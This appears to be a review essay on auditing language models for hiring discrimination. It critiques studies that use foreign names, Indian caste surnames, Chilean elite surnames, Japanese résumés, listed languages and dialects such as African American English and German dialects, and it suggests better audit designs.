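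Leininger and colleagues point out that recoverable information isn't evidence of discrimination, because a screening system may not use it. If a model writes each résumé with the name in the prompt, the applications will differ in more than the name, so auditors should write the résumés first and add the names afterward.

### Foreign names on American résumés

An audit can use names from many countries and still test only hiring in the US. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) used Zulu, Twi (a language of Ghana), Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, Mexican, British and American names, but every résumé and job description was in English and set in the United States. Twelve models rated how well each applicant fitted a job, from 1 to 10, across 40 occupational groups.

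The analysis sorts applicants into the usual American categories of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic. The Zulu and Twi names evidently represent Black applicants, and the Japanese and Chinese names represent Asian ones. A model that reads an American résumé from Nobuhle Khuyameni may infer that she is an immigrant, so her score is weak evidence of how it would treat Latoya Washington. It is equally weak evidence for South Africa, where a Zulu name is ordinary and an employer might be comparing her with applicants who have Xhosa or Afrikaans names.

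The names also have problems. They came from Faker, a program that makes up personal details for testing software, and nobody seems to have checked its output. Three of the five applicants labelled as Mexican men are named Lucía, Juana and Blanca, and those labelled as Ghanaian women include a Benjamin and a Kwaku. A few applicants have the title "Dr.", which suggests an extra qualification. The American names, which presumably represent White applicants, include Mark Banks, although most Americans named Banks are Black.

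Iso and colleagues found racial bias in about 80% of occupations for Llama 1, an early model from Meta, but almost none in its successors or in OpenAI's models. Models from the French company Mistral still showed some. The trend is plausible, but the researchers' regression, like the German classifier, sets weak effects to exactly zero. A zero therefore means only that the regression found no clear effect, which is a weaker result than passing an equivalence test. Even GPT-3.5 appears nearly free of racial bias, although Lippens found that it favored White American names over Black ones, as did Gao and colleagues. The mislabeled names would also have made any gender bias harder to detect.

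### Beyond western Europe

These four studies cover neighboring countries (Belgium, the Netherlands, France and Germany), and their migrant groups overlap a good deal. There is less research on countries further away, and it often relies on other signals. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) is an audit for India that uses caste surnames, which raise separate questions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compares Chinese, Malay and Caucasian applicants, but removes the names and signals ethnicity through other résumé details.

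We found no audits set in Africa or the Middle East that test language models for hiring bias. An employer in Lagos or Dubai who wants to know whether a model treats local applicants fairly can consult only studies of African and Arab names in Western settings.

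## Do surnames that mark caste or class change a model's decisions?

A surname can also signal social differences between people who share a nationality and a language. In India many surnames signal caste, and in Chile a few signal an upper-class family. A model is unlikely to assume that applicants with these names are foreign, as it might with a Turkish name in Flanders, but an auditor needs a good deal of local knowledge to choose the names.

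### How a surname signals caste

Caste is a hereditary system that ranks communities and historically tied them to particular occupations. The Indian government recognizes three disadvantaged categories. The Scheduled Castes are communities that others treated as "untouchable", and many of their members call themselves Dalits. The Scheduled Tribes are indigenous peoples. The Other Backward Classes rank above the Scheduled Castes but below upper castes such as the Brahmins.

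Some surnames clearly indicate one category. *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) lists Valmiki as a Scheduled Caste surname, Boro as Scheduled Tribe and Mishra as dominant caste. Other surnames are ambiguous. The table shows group shares from *outkast*, a program by Laohaprapanon and Sood based on India's 2011 Socio-Economic and Caste Census in 19 states.

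| Surname | Scheduled Castes | Scheduled Tribes | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | 0.9% | 0.3% | 98.8% |
| Patel | 0.8% | 15.0% | 84.3% |
| Lal | 31.1% | 10.7% | 58.2% |

According to *Can AI Judge You?*, about 29% of Indians belonged to the Scheduled Castes or Tribes in the same census, so the 42% for Lal makes the surname only weak evidence of caste. Zaveri and Shah classified surnames by their largest group, so a name like Lal counted as "other". The census data also put Brahmins and the Other Backward Classes in the same column, so they can't identify an upper-caste surname.

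Many Dalits have no surname, so an audit that gives every applicant a surname leaves them out. Some Dalits have taken ambiguous or upper-caste surnames to avoid discrimination. *Changing Names, Unchanging Caste, and the Law in India* (Singh, 2026) explains that whole communities also replaced stigmatized names with new ones, such as Jatav and Balmiki, which then became signs of low caste themselves.

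What a surname signals also varies by region. Rajput suggests more social power in northern India, where that caste is large and dominant, than in the south, according to an article in The Conversation. The census program now requires users to enter a state and a birth year for every lookup, partly to protect privacy. Its developers warn in the documentation for the current version, appeler's *Outkast*, that people of different castes, regions, languages and religions may share a surname.

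A model's output may not reflect these local differences. When Zaveri and Shah had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generate names for workers in each of 641 Indian districts, the caste mix hardly changed between districts, although the real mix varies widely.

### What Indian employers did

Thorat and Attewell published the best-known Indian correspondence audit in 2007. According to Rediff, the researchers sent 4,808 applications for 548 graduate-level jobs and changed only the names. *Urban Labour Market Discrimination* (Thorat, Attewell and Rizvi, 2009), a later report on the experiment, found that applicants with Dalit names had about two thirds of the odds of an interview that applicants with high-caste Hindu names had. For applicants with Muslim names, the odds were about one third of the high-caste odds. If 10% of the high-caste applicants had got an interview, about 7% of the Dalit applicants and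 under 4% of the Muslim applicants would have got one.

Bertrand and Mullainathan helped run a second experiment, *Labor market discrimination in Delhi* (2009), which sent 3,160 résumés to 371 job openings. Caste made no detectable difference for software jobs. Call centers favored upper-caste applicants over those from the Other Backward Classes and, to a lesser extent, the Scheduled Castes. The researchers found no discrimination against Muslims in either kind of job. Siddique (2008), in *Caste Based Discrimination*, found that low-caste applicants had to send 20% more résumés than high-caste applicants to get the same number of callbacks. Indian employers therefore discriminate by caste in some jobs, but less uniformly than the 2007 audit alone would suggest.

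### Two audits that disagree

Zaveri and Shah ran 1,000 rounds of a shortlisting experiment. In each round, they gave the model twelve résumés for an engineering job and told it to choose three applicants. Four résumés carried a Scheduled Caste surname, four a Scheduled Tribe surname and four a surname from the rest of the population. The researchers matched names and résumés at random and described the role as one "with open ended requirements". In a second version, they first showed the model three résumés of "previously hired applicants", one from each group, as a guide. The table gives each group's share of the places, which would be about a third under equal treatment.

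| Model | Scheduled Castes | Scheduled Tribes | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 24% | 12% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 with example hires | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| GPT-4 with example hires | 34% | 29% | 37% |

Without the examples, GPT-3.5 shortlisted applicants from the rest of the population 7.6 times as often as Scheduled Caste applicants, and GPT-4 did so 2.7 times as often. Both ratios are far above the 1.2 that Siddique found for employers, and with 3,000 choices per model, they can't be due to chance.

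But the design may have enlarged the gap. The model had to pick three people from a group with similar qualifications, and the prompt gave it almost nothing to judge them by. The researchers also don't state in the main text whether they shuffled the applicants. If they listed the groups in a fixed order, with the Scheduled Tribes last, a preference for applicants near the top would produce the same ranking. Bhetwal and colleagues found a very strong preference of this kind in small models choosing between two names.

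The example hires nearly closed the gap in GPT-4. Zaveri and Shah call this training, but it only adds text to the prompt. The examples may have given the model something besides names to base its decisions on, or they may have suggested that the employer wanted a mix of castes. The comparison could also miss some discrimination, because "everyone else" includes the Other Backward Classes, the group that fared worst with call centers in Delhi.

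In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb found no such preference in four newer models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They took surnames from the 2011 caste census and made 80 named versions of each résumé, half with men's first names and half with women's. The models scored each version from 0 to 100 against a specific job description. Neither the scores nor the shortlisting decisions differed significantly between Scheduled Caste or Tribe surnames and the control surnames. The paper also cites an experiment in which Rao and colleagues found no significant effect of caste-associated names in Indian interview transcripts.

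The researchers don't report the size of the average difference or an interval for it, so a small effect remains possible. Their method did detect some name effects in a parallel experiment with first names from five ethnic groups, where Nemotron's scores differed significantly in 29 comparisons between groups, while the other three models showed no significant differences.

A bigger worry is that some surnames may be mislabeled. The disadvantaged group includes Yadav, but the Yadavs are among the best-known communities of the Other Backward Classes. It also includes Nadar, a surname that belongs mainly to a community Tamil Nadu classifies as backward rather than as a Scheduled Caste. If many surnames on the list are mislabeled, the audit compared two mixed groups, and averaging could have hidden a real caste effect.

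All the models in both audits associated caste with work to some degree. When Zaveri and Shah gave GPT-3.5 only a name and told it to invent the person's job, it gave technical, professional or managerial jobs to 74% of people from the rest of the population, but to only 2% of those with Scheduled Tribe surnames. The pattern was similar for the names of 6,077 real graduates of a leading management school, all of whom had an MBA. When Roy and colleagues had their four models invent names for people in various occupations, only 8 to 11% of the names belonged to the Scheduled Castes or Tribes. In that audit, the association had no detectable average effect on scores.

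### Why two names can get very different scores

Roy and colleagues found no average effect, but some pairs of names got very different scores on the same résumé after the researchers removed required qualifications from it.

| Model and job | Name from the disadvantaged group | Control name | Both names, original résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, mid-level IT | Pooja Nadar, 55 | Pooja Duraisamy, 78 | 85 |
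| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, orthopedic surgeon | Rahul Damor, 30 | Rahul Tiwari, 70 | 72 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, senior legal | Sneha Yadav, 78 | Sneha Jha, 55 | 88 |

The researchers picked these pairs out after seeing the results, and comparing enough scores will turn up large gaps even if caste has no effect. Suppose every score varies at random with a standard deviation of 8 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √2 × 8, or about 11.3 points, so about 4% of pairs will differ by 23 points or more. Among 2,000 pairs, that is about 84, roughly half in each direction, and there is a better than even chance that at least one pair will differ by 40 points or more.

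Individual surnames could also have effects that cancel out. A model might favor applicants named Damor and disfavor those named Nadar for reasons unrelated to caste, such as a well-known person with the name. Repeating the same two prompts many times would show whether a gap is stable. But even a stable penalty for Nadar would only be an effect of that surname, and an auditor would need to find the same pattern across many surnames to attribute it to caste.

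The two names in each pair got the same score on the original résumé. When the résumé lacks a requirement, the decision is probably closer, so a small detail can change the score a lot. The difference matters to the applicant whatever its cause. An employer with a cut-off of 60 would interview Pooja Duraisamy and reject Pooja Nadar, and a lucky score for someone else with a Dalit surname wouldn't help Nadar.

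### Ten elite surnames in Chile

American first names signal both race and class, which makes the two hard to separate. Chilean surnames can signal class alone, and Abdullah X used them to test whether models that associate a surname more strongly with high status also favor it more in decisions.

The ten elite surnames are based on research by Bro and Mendoza, who studied the records of more than four million Santiago residents. They found that high-status surnames formed their own cluster and were concentrated in wealthy neighborhoods. Abdullah X compared these surnames with ten common ones and ten rare ones. Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts, giving 8,256 responses.

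The association score is the average number of points, out of 100, that a model gave to high-status schools and universities when guessing where someone with the surname had studied. For the decisions, the models scored 192 invented profiles of applicants for university admission, a job, a research fellowship or legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence and appeared in versions with an elite surname, a common surname and no name.

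The table shows how much higher elite surnames scored than common ones. The decision effect is in standard deviations of each model's scores, because the models used the scale very differently.

| Model | Association, in points | Decision effect | Within ±0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.000 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.002 | yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | −0.002 | yes |
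| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.049 | not shown |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.031 | yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | −0.021 | yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.095 | not shown |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | −0.034 | not shown |

The association was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. Rarity doesn't explain it, since elite surnames also got significantly more high-status points than rare ones in all eight models. The differences ranged from 7.9 points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 61.9 for Gemini.

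Gemini and Claude had the strongest associations, yet they scored applicants with elite and common surnames almost identically. Only Llama gave elite surnames a statistically significant advantage, and that advantage was just 0.15 points on the model's own scale. With eight models tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

### How small is "near zero"?

Abdullah X fixed the equivalence margin at 0.10 standard deviations before collecting the data. Five models passed the equivalence test, although Qwen's interval suggests it passed only narrowly. The estimates for the two GPT models slightly favored common surnames but were too imprecise to pass.

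A shift of 0.10 standard deviations could matter in hiring. If an employer interviews everyone above a score that 20% of applicants reach, and the scores follow a bell curve, raising one group's scores by 0.10 standard deviations increases its interview rate to about 23%. That 3-point gap is nearly as large as the 3.2-point callback gap in Boston and Chicago. So a model could pass the test and still have a gap that people would care about. The estimates for the five models that passed are more reassuring, since a shift of 0.03 would raise the rate by less than one point.

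Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20. A correlation over so few models is very imprecise. The usual way to calculate its 95% interval uses the inverse hyperbolic tangent (artanh) of the correlation r and the number of models n:

interval for artanh(r) = artanh(0.20) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

With n = 8, the correlation could be anywhere between about −0.59 and +0.79, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Abdullah X acknowledges that the estimate is imprecise.

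Even the sign of the correlation depends on the unit. The correlation is 0.20 with decision effects in raw points, but about −0.19 with the standardized effects from the table. A raw point means much more for DeepSeek and Llama, which used only a narrow range of scores, than for the GPT models.

Comparing matched pairs of elite and common surnames within each model gives 80 data points and a correlation of 0.07. This is more precise, but the 80 points aren't independent, because they come from ten surname pairs tested on the same eight models. Nearly all the decision effects are also close to zero, which leaves little variation for the associations to predict. The result for Gemini and Claude is the best evidence that a strong association need not affect decisions.

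Associations can still predict decisions. In Tonneau and colleagues' experiment, a model's guess about a user's race predicted its advice. But that experiment compared users of the same model, while the Chilean correlation mostly reflects differences between models.

The Chilean experiment also gave surnames little chance to affect decisions. In the main version, the prompts specified how much weight to give each kind of evidence, so the task was close to arithmetic. Gemini's ranking of the profiles had a correlation of 0.996 with the ranking calculated from those weights. Because recruiters rarely give a model such exact instructions, Abdullah X also tried prompts without the weights. Mistral then scored profiles with elite surnames about one point higher, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

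Qwen scored profiles lower when they included a surname, whatever its status. Compared with the same profile without a name, the score was 2.7 points lower with an elite surname, 3.3 lower with a common one and 5.8 lower with a rare one. The figure for rare surnames comes from a smaller set of profiles and is uncertain, but an audit that compared only elite and common surnames would have missed this larger drop.

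Abdullah X had planned to repeat some prompts and to try an English-language setting if spending stayed below $6.75. The main experiment and some repairs had already cost $7.10, so neither check was run, though extending the experiment would evidently be cheap.

### Elite surnames in the United States and Thailand

In *Algorithmic Inheritance*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) reached a different conclusion, based on 72,000 ratings by a single model, GPT-4o mini. For each country, they used 150 real surnames and 150 misspelled versions of them. The real surnames were 50 from very rich families, 50 from famous or royally connected "legacy" families and 50 common ones.

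The model rated each surname from 0 to 10 on questions such as how intelligent the person probably was and how likely a hiring manager would be to shortlist them. The first set of prompts gave no information about the person except the surname. In both countries, the model rated people with rich and legacy surnames as wealthier and more intelligent than people with common ones. In Thailand, legacy surnames also raised the score for an executive job by 0.14 points.

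The researchers report a similar advantage for rich American surnames, but their estimate of 0.124 points lies outside the printed interval of 0.200 to 0.680, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. For entry-level jobs in the United States, however, legacy surnames lowered the score by 0.57 points and rich ones by 0.51. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the model treated wealthy people as unlikely to want such jobs. An elite surname is therefore an advantage only for some jobs, even when the model has no other information about the applicant.

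In this experiment, the model's associations with surnames predicted its decisions. When it rated an American surname one point higher for intelligence, it tended to rate that surname about half a point higher for an executive job. In Thailand the figure was 0.16 points. But the model guessed both ratings from the surname alone, so a relationship between them is unsurprising and doesn't show that the model would rely on the surname once it had a résumé.

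The experiment also had no group of rare surnames like Abdullah X's. The model rated the elite surnames as much less common than the ordinary ones, so the effects of status and rarity are hard to separate. The results for misspelled surnames suggest that this problem matters. In Thailand, misspelled legacy surnames raised the intelligence rating by 0.51 points, compared with 0.66 for the real ones. In the United States, however, misspelled elite surnames often lowered the hiring scores. An unusual surname may therefore raise a model's rating of a candidate's intelligence but lower the candidate's hiring score.

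Pataranutaporn and colleagues then added the applicant's grades, honors, technical skills and special skills, and the effect of surnames on perceived intelligence shrank sharply. When all four qualifications were poor, the advantage of a Thai legacy surname fell from 0.66 to 0.09 points and just missed statistical significance. When qualifications were strong, legacy surnames had no significant effect in either country. The researchers conclude that qualifications reduce the bias without eliminating it, but the Thai result is weak evidence that any bias remains. They report this comparison only for perceived intelligence, not for the hiring scores.

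### How much else the model knew

The four experiments differ most obviously in how much the model had to go on besides the surname.

| Experiment | Other information | Task | Effect of high-status surnames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, first prompts | none | rate one person | mixed: higher for some executive jobs, lower for US entry-level jobs |
| Zaveri and Shah | résumé, vague requirements | choose 3 of 12 | large advantage |
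| *Can AI Judge You?* | résumé, specific job description | score one résumé | no significant average effect |
| Abdullah X | four kinds of evidence, with weights | score one profile | close to zero |

A simple explanation is that a model relies on the surname when it has little else to use. Zaveri and Shah's model was given twelve résumés but no reason to prefer one engineer to another, so the amount of text can't fully explain the results. Roy and colleagues likewise think a clear job description helps explain why they found little or no bias.

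There is some evidence that surnames marking caste affect human decisions. In *Discrimination by Teachers* (Ramachandran, Rustagi and Soldani, 2025), 1,733 teachers in northern India graded language exams that differed only in the quality of the answers and the student's surname. The study used surnames common in each state so that teachers could easily recognize the caste. Good answers got about the same grade whether or not the surname belonged to a Scheduled Caste, but weak answers lost an extra 0.29 standard deviations if it did. The teachers could always see the answers, so missing information about the student's work doesn't explain the difference.

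For models, the explanation is still uncertain because the experiments also differ in other ways. The two that report an advantage for high-status surnames used OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier, while the two that found little or no effect used models that were current in 2026. One of the experiments required a choice between applicants, so even a slight preference could determine the decision. Only Pataranutaporn and colleagues directly compared the same surnames and model with and without qualifications, and their comparison concerns perceived intelligence.

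An auditor could test the explanation by giving one current model the same Indian surnames with increasing amounts of information: the name alone, a short application form, a full résumé, then a résumé with a specific job description. At each stage, the model should score applicants individually and also choose a shortlist from applicants listed in random order. The short form deserves particular attention because applicants for entry-level jobs often have little experience to list.

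## Does the result change with language or dialect?

Lippens suspected that ChatGPT rated White American names lower because they didn't match his Dutch-language applications. He had no applications in English, so he couldn't check whether the same names would have been rated higher on those.

Auditors can write the prompt and résumé in another language, choose names from another language, or have the applicant write in a dialect. An audit in a new country usually changes the first two together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. For example, a vacancy in Antwerp might be in Dutch or English, and the applicant might be called Peeters or Kowalski. An auditor who tests all four combinations can see whether Kowalski does worse than Peeters in both languages or only in Dutch.

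### Japanese résumés

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models entirely in Japanese. They took 60 anonymized American résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to convert them into the standard Japanese format, the *rirekisho*. The models played a recruiter at a fictional Japanese company and scored each résumé from 1 to 10 for two jobs, such as finance manager and secretary. Every résumé appeared under twelve men's and twelve women's first names, always with the surname Sato, the most common in Japan.

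Women's names scored 0.16 points higher than men's on average (95% interval 0.12 to 0.20). Scores are whole numbers, so this is equivalent to the woman scoring one point higher in about one pair out of six and tying in the rest. GPT-4o favored women most, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only model without a significant preference. The models also rated women higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture, although women hold only about 11% of management positions in Japan.

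Audits in English, including Gaebler and colleagues', had already found that models tend to favor women, and Hoffstedde and colleagues found a preference in the same direction in a Japanese setting. But they changed the language, the company and the résumé format together and ran no English version, so we can't tell whether any of these changes made the preference stronger or weaker. The résumés also still described American careers.

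The first names are also a weakness because they came from a list of babies born between 2008 and 2022. The oldest people on that list are about 18, which is young for a doctor or a finance manager. This probably affects men's and women's names alike. Judging by the number of comparisons, the main estimate also appears to use only the five pairs in which both names are equally long, so one unusual name could affect the result.

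The result concerns only gender. Every applicant was called Sato, so the experiment provides no evidence that findings about ethnicity transfer to Japan. To test that, an auditor would have to compare Sato with a minority surname, such as the Korean name Kim.

The researchers also had a program replace the names with a placeholder. In the four models they could test this way, the women's advantage fell from 0.139 points to almost zero. They conclude that models infer gender mainly from the name, but the name was the only difference between the two versions, so removing it made them identical and had to eliminate the advantage. A real *rirekisho* also has a photograph, and the text alone can reveal gender, as it did in Leininger and colleagues' German résumés.

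Two other results are more useful to an auditor. Telling the models to ignore the applicant's name and gender only reduced the preference from 0.162 to 0.137 points. And even with the setting meant to make a model's answers repeatable, the scores differed 17% of the time when the two versions were identical.

### The wording of the job advertisement

Translating a job advertisement can also change its tone, and tone alone can change which group a model favors. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small models rate how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The "linguistic triggers" are the wording of the advertisements, which were all in English, so the study doesn't show whether results hold in other languages or countries. The prompt also stated the candidate's race instead of using a name, and gave no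 other background.

The researchers wrote two versions of each of 20 advertisements, one emphasizing equal opportunity and the other tradition and "seamless cultural fit". The table gives the average recommendation on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Candidate's stated race | Equal-opportunity wording | Cultural-fit wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 |
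| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that cultural-fit wording penalizes candidates who aren't White. Their scores did fall further, but White candidates still had the lowest average under both wordings. What changed was the size of the gap: Black candidates were 1.29 points ahead of White ones with the first wording and 0.09 points ahead with the second. (One model, Mistral, did rate the other groups below White candidates when the advertisement emphasized cultural fit.)

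The gaps would probably be smaller with full résumés, since these models were given almost no information except race. Still, an auditor who finds a different gap in German than in English should check whether the German advertisement simply sounds more traditional. Using several advertisements in each language would help.

### Indian and British interviews

People from different countries speak English differently. For *Invisible Filters* (2025), Rao, Nagarajan Venkatesan and colleagues recorded video interviews with 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland. They transcribed the answers, replaced names and places with placeholders, and had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 rate the transcripts from 1 to 5.

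Both models rated the Indian transcripts significantly lower for hireability than the British ones. GPT-4o's median score was 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and 3.25 for the British. The models also gave lower scores to answers with longer sentences. But a gap of 0.44 points remained after adjusting for sentence length, vocabulary, readability and expressions of confidence, so these features don't explain most of the difference.

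The difference between the two groups may not be due to bias, because they gave different answers and differed in more than nationality. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older and so probably had more work experience to talk about. The British participants were also native English speakers. The transcription software can make more mistakes with non-Western accents, although a check of 30% of the transcripts found that most errors were in names and places. Rao and colleagues acknowledge these problems. A better test would use the same answers written in both Indian and British English.

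They tested names separately, using 50 of the Indian transcripts and only GPT-4o. Each transcript appeared under eight names, one for every combination of gender, upper or lower caste, and northern or southern India. Caste and region had no significant effect. Slight differences by gender were no longer significant in a follow-up test.

The test used only 50 transcripts and one model, so this null result doesn't rule out a small effect. The researchers also suggest that GPT-4o may not have recognized caste from the names. All the names were Indian, so the test couldn't detect a preference for British ones, and its results don't show that the model penalizes Indian speech but not Indian names. Testing that would require putting British names on Indian transcripts and Indian names on British ones.

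### Languages listed on a résumé

A résumé can reveal ethnicity without a name if it lists the languages the applicant speaks. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested this in Singapore, where about 74% of residents are Chinese, 14% Malay and 9% Indian. They generated 100 résumés without names for real local vacancies, then added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman.

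The models identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash could still identify it when the researchers had removed every detail except the languages, but failed once they removed those too. This shows that a line such as "English, Tamil" is enough. Other details may also be enough, but the researchers always removed the languages last, so they never tested whether volunteering at a mosque, for example, would reveal ethnicity by itself.

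Eighteen models then compared each résumé with a version that left out the added details, and also scored the résumés one at a time. Résumés with Chinese and Caucasian details tended to do best, and those with Malay and Indian details worst. Chinese men had the highest average rank in both tests. The differences were modest. For occupations with a fairly even mix of men and women, résumés with Chinese details won 65% of their comparisons and those with Indian details won 58%. All groups won more than half, presumably because extra information usually helps.

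Hobbies and activities can suggest useful skills, so the researchers repeated the comparison with four models and changed only the languages. The résumés with Chinese languages won most often in all four models, but the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points in a Mistral model to 13.3 in GPT-5 mini.

Tan and colleagues treat the applicants' languages as irrelevant because no vacancy required a particular language. That is debatable, since an employer in a mostly Chinese city may reasonably value Mandarin. The Caucasian applicants also had three languages each, while most of the others had two, so a model that rates applicants higher for knowing more languages would favor them. An auditor could separate the effect of language skills from that of ethnicity by giving every applicant the same number of languages and stating that the job requires only English.

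*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that fluency in Spanish affected the hiring decisions of one model, QwQ-32B. If French, German and Mandarin had the same effect, the model would probably be reacting to multilingualism rather than to a Hispanic background. The researchers tried to separate these explanations by testing all four languages in four other models, but found no significant effect after correcting for multiple tests. QwQ-32B wasn't among those models, so its reaction to Spanish remains unexplained.

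### Applicants who write in dialect

African American English is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Many Black Americans speak it, though by no means all. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, were the first to show that language models judge people by it. (This Hofmann is not the Hoffmann who audited Gemini in France.)

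The researchers adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speaker. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers used about 2,000 pairs of tweets in which one was a translation of the other, plus 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect. They tested twelve versions of five models, including GPT-4.

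The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

The models also matched writers to jobs based on their tweets. They associated the dialect most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Occupations more strongly associated with the dialect tended to have lower prestige, and the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. Few employers would match people to jobs this way, so the experiment shows a prejudice that could affect hiring but doesn't measure how much it would affect a real application.

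Törnberg's experiment is closer to hiring and covers newer models. The 19 models that had rated the names also judged 15 short self-introductions, each written in both standard and African American English. African American English lowered the rate of "yes" answers on hireability by an average of 30.5 percentage points, whereas Black names had raised it by 3.1. The rate fell in all 19 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 14.

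The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because changing the name alters one word while changing the dialect alters most sentences, and the two experiments used different introductions. But the direction is clear, and an auditor who had tested only names would have concluded that these models favor Black applicants.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models were biased against African American English both when they judged texts separately and when they were shown the two dialect versions together. Telling the models which dialect the text was in made the bias stronger.

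### German and Nigerian dialects

The bias extends beyond American dialects to German ones. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models on seven German dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. They took 350 texts from dialect editions of Wikipedia, used GPT-4o to translate them into standard German, and had a native speaker correct the translations. They then gave each model a dialect text and its translation, presented as the work of two writers, and prompted it to choose, for example, which writer should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker.

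The researchers scored the decisions like this:

bias = (stereotypical decisions − counter-stereotypical decisions) ÷ all decisions

A score of 0 means no bias, and a score of 1 means that the model always gives the dialect writer the job that requires less education. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, so it made the stereotypical choice about 95% of the time. Like other forced choices, this test may exaggerate a slight preference, because the model had to give each writer a different job.

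A model might also treat dialect as bad spelling. To check this, Bui and colleagues altered about half the words in the standard texts at random. The models generally linked negative traits more strongly to the dialect than to these garbled texts, so mistakes alone don't explain the bias. Larger models also tended to be more biased than smaller ones from the same developer, as Hofmann and colleagues had found for African American English.

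These results support extending a finding about dialect to German, but they aren't evidence of ethnic bias. Bavarian speakers mostly belong to Germany's ethnic majority, so a surname audit comparing Müller with Yılmaz wouldn't detect prejudice against them. Germans also rarely write formal texts in dialect, so it is more likely to appear in a chat or a transcribed interview than in a résumé.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that, in prompts about housing, ten models linked Nigerian Pidgin and African American English to more negative adjectives than standard American English. The models sometimes linked Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige in Nigeria than Pidgin, to more positive ones. Both Nigerian varieties suggest a Nigerian writer, so the models were reacting at least partly to the prestige of the variety. An audit that used only Nigerian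 surnames couldn't detect this difference.

### Why names and dialect give different results

The most likely explanation is that developers didn't cover dialect in the training that Törnberg thinks reversed the gap for names. A gap between names is embarrassing for the developer and easy to find, since anyone can swap Emily for Lakisha and compare the scores, but a penalty for dialect is harder to spot.

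There is some direct evidence that training a model on people's ratings of its answers reduces bias when a prompt mentions race, but not when it uses African American English. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained in this way. When the prompt mentioned race, the favorability of the adjectives that the models linked to African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt used African American English instead, it stayed at about −1. Bone and colleagues' finding that a gap between names nearly disappeared after post-training is consistent with this, but none of these experiments tested names and dialect in the same model before and after post-training.

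A model may also penalize the writing without inferring the applicant's race. In Tonneau and colleagues' experiment, dialect, unlike names, often produced a gap, although the models rarely identified the writer as Black. If a model rates the dialect as unprofessional, a White applicant who writes the same way will also get a lower score. But the penalty will affect more Black applicants, so the employer's decisions will still differ by race.

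Suppose a model advances 50% of applicants who write in standard English and 40% of those who use dialect, whatever their names. If 20% of Black applicants and 2% of White applicants use dialect, the model will advance 48% of the Black applicants and 49.8% of the White ones. A name-based audit gives everyone the same standard English résumé, so it will find no gap. It misses both the 1.8-point difference between the groups and the 10-point penalty for using dialect.

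An auditor can look for both effects by writing four versions of the same answers, pairing a Black or White name with dialect or standard English. If dialect lowers the applicant's score more under a Black name, the model is combining the two cues, whereas an equal drop under both names means it is responding to the writing alone. A fifth version in casual standard English would show whether any informal writing gets the same penalty. The dialect should appear where applicants would use it, such as a transcribed interview or a chat with a recruiting program, since a résumé consists mostly of job titles and dates.

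## How long does a finding stay true?

An audit goes out of date when its names come to signal something different or when the model it tested changes. What names signal changes over decades, and an auditor can look up those changes, but a company can replace a model overnight, and the employers who use it may not notice.

### First names and the year of birth

The first names on Bertrand and Mullainathan's list suited applicants in their twenties when the résumés went out in 2001 and 2002. People given those names in the 1970s are now about fifty, so an auditor who reuses the list for an entry-level job is giving applicants names typical of people about twice their age.

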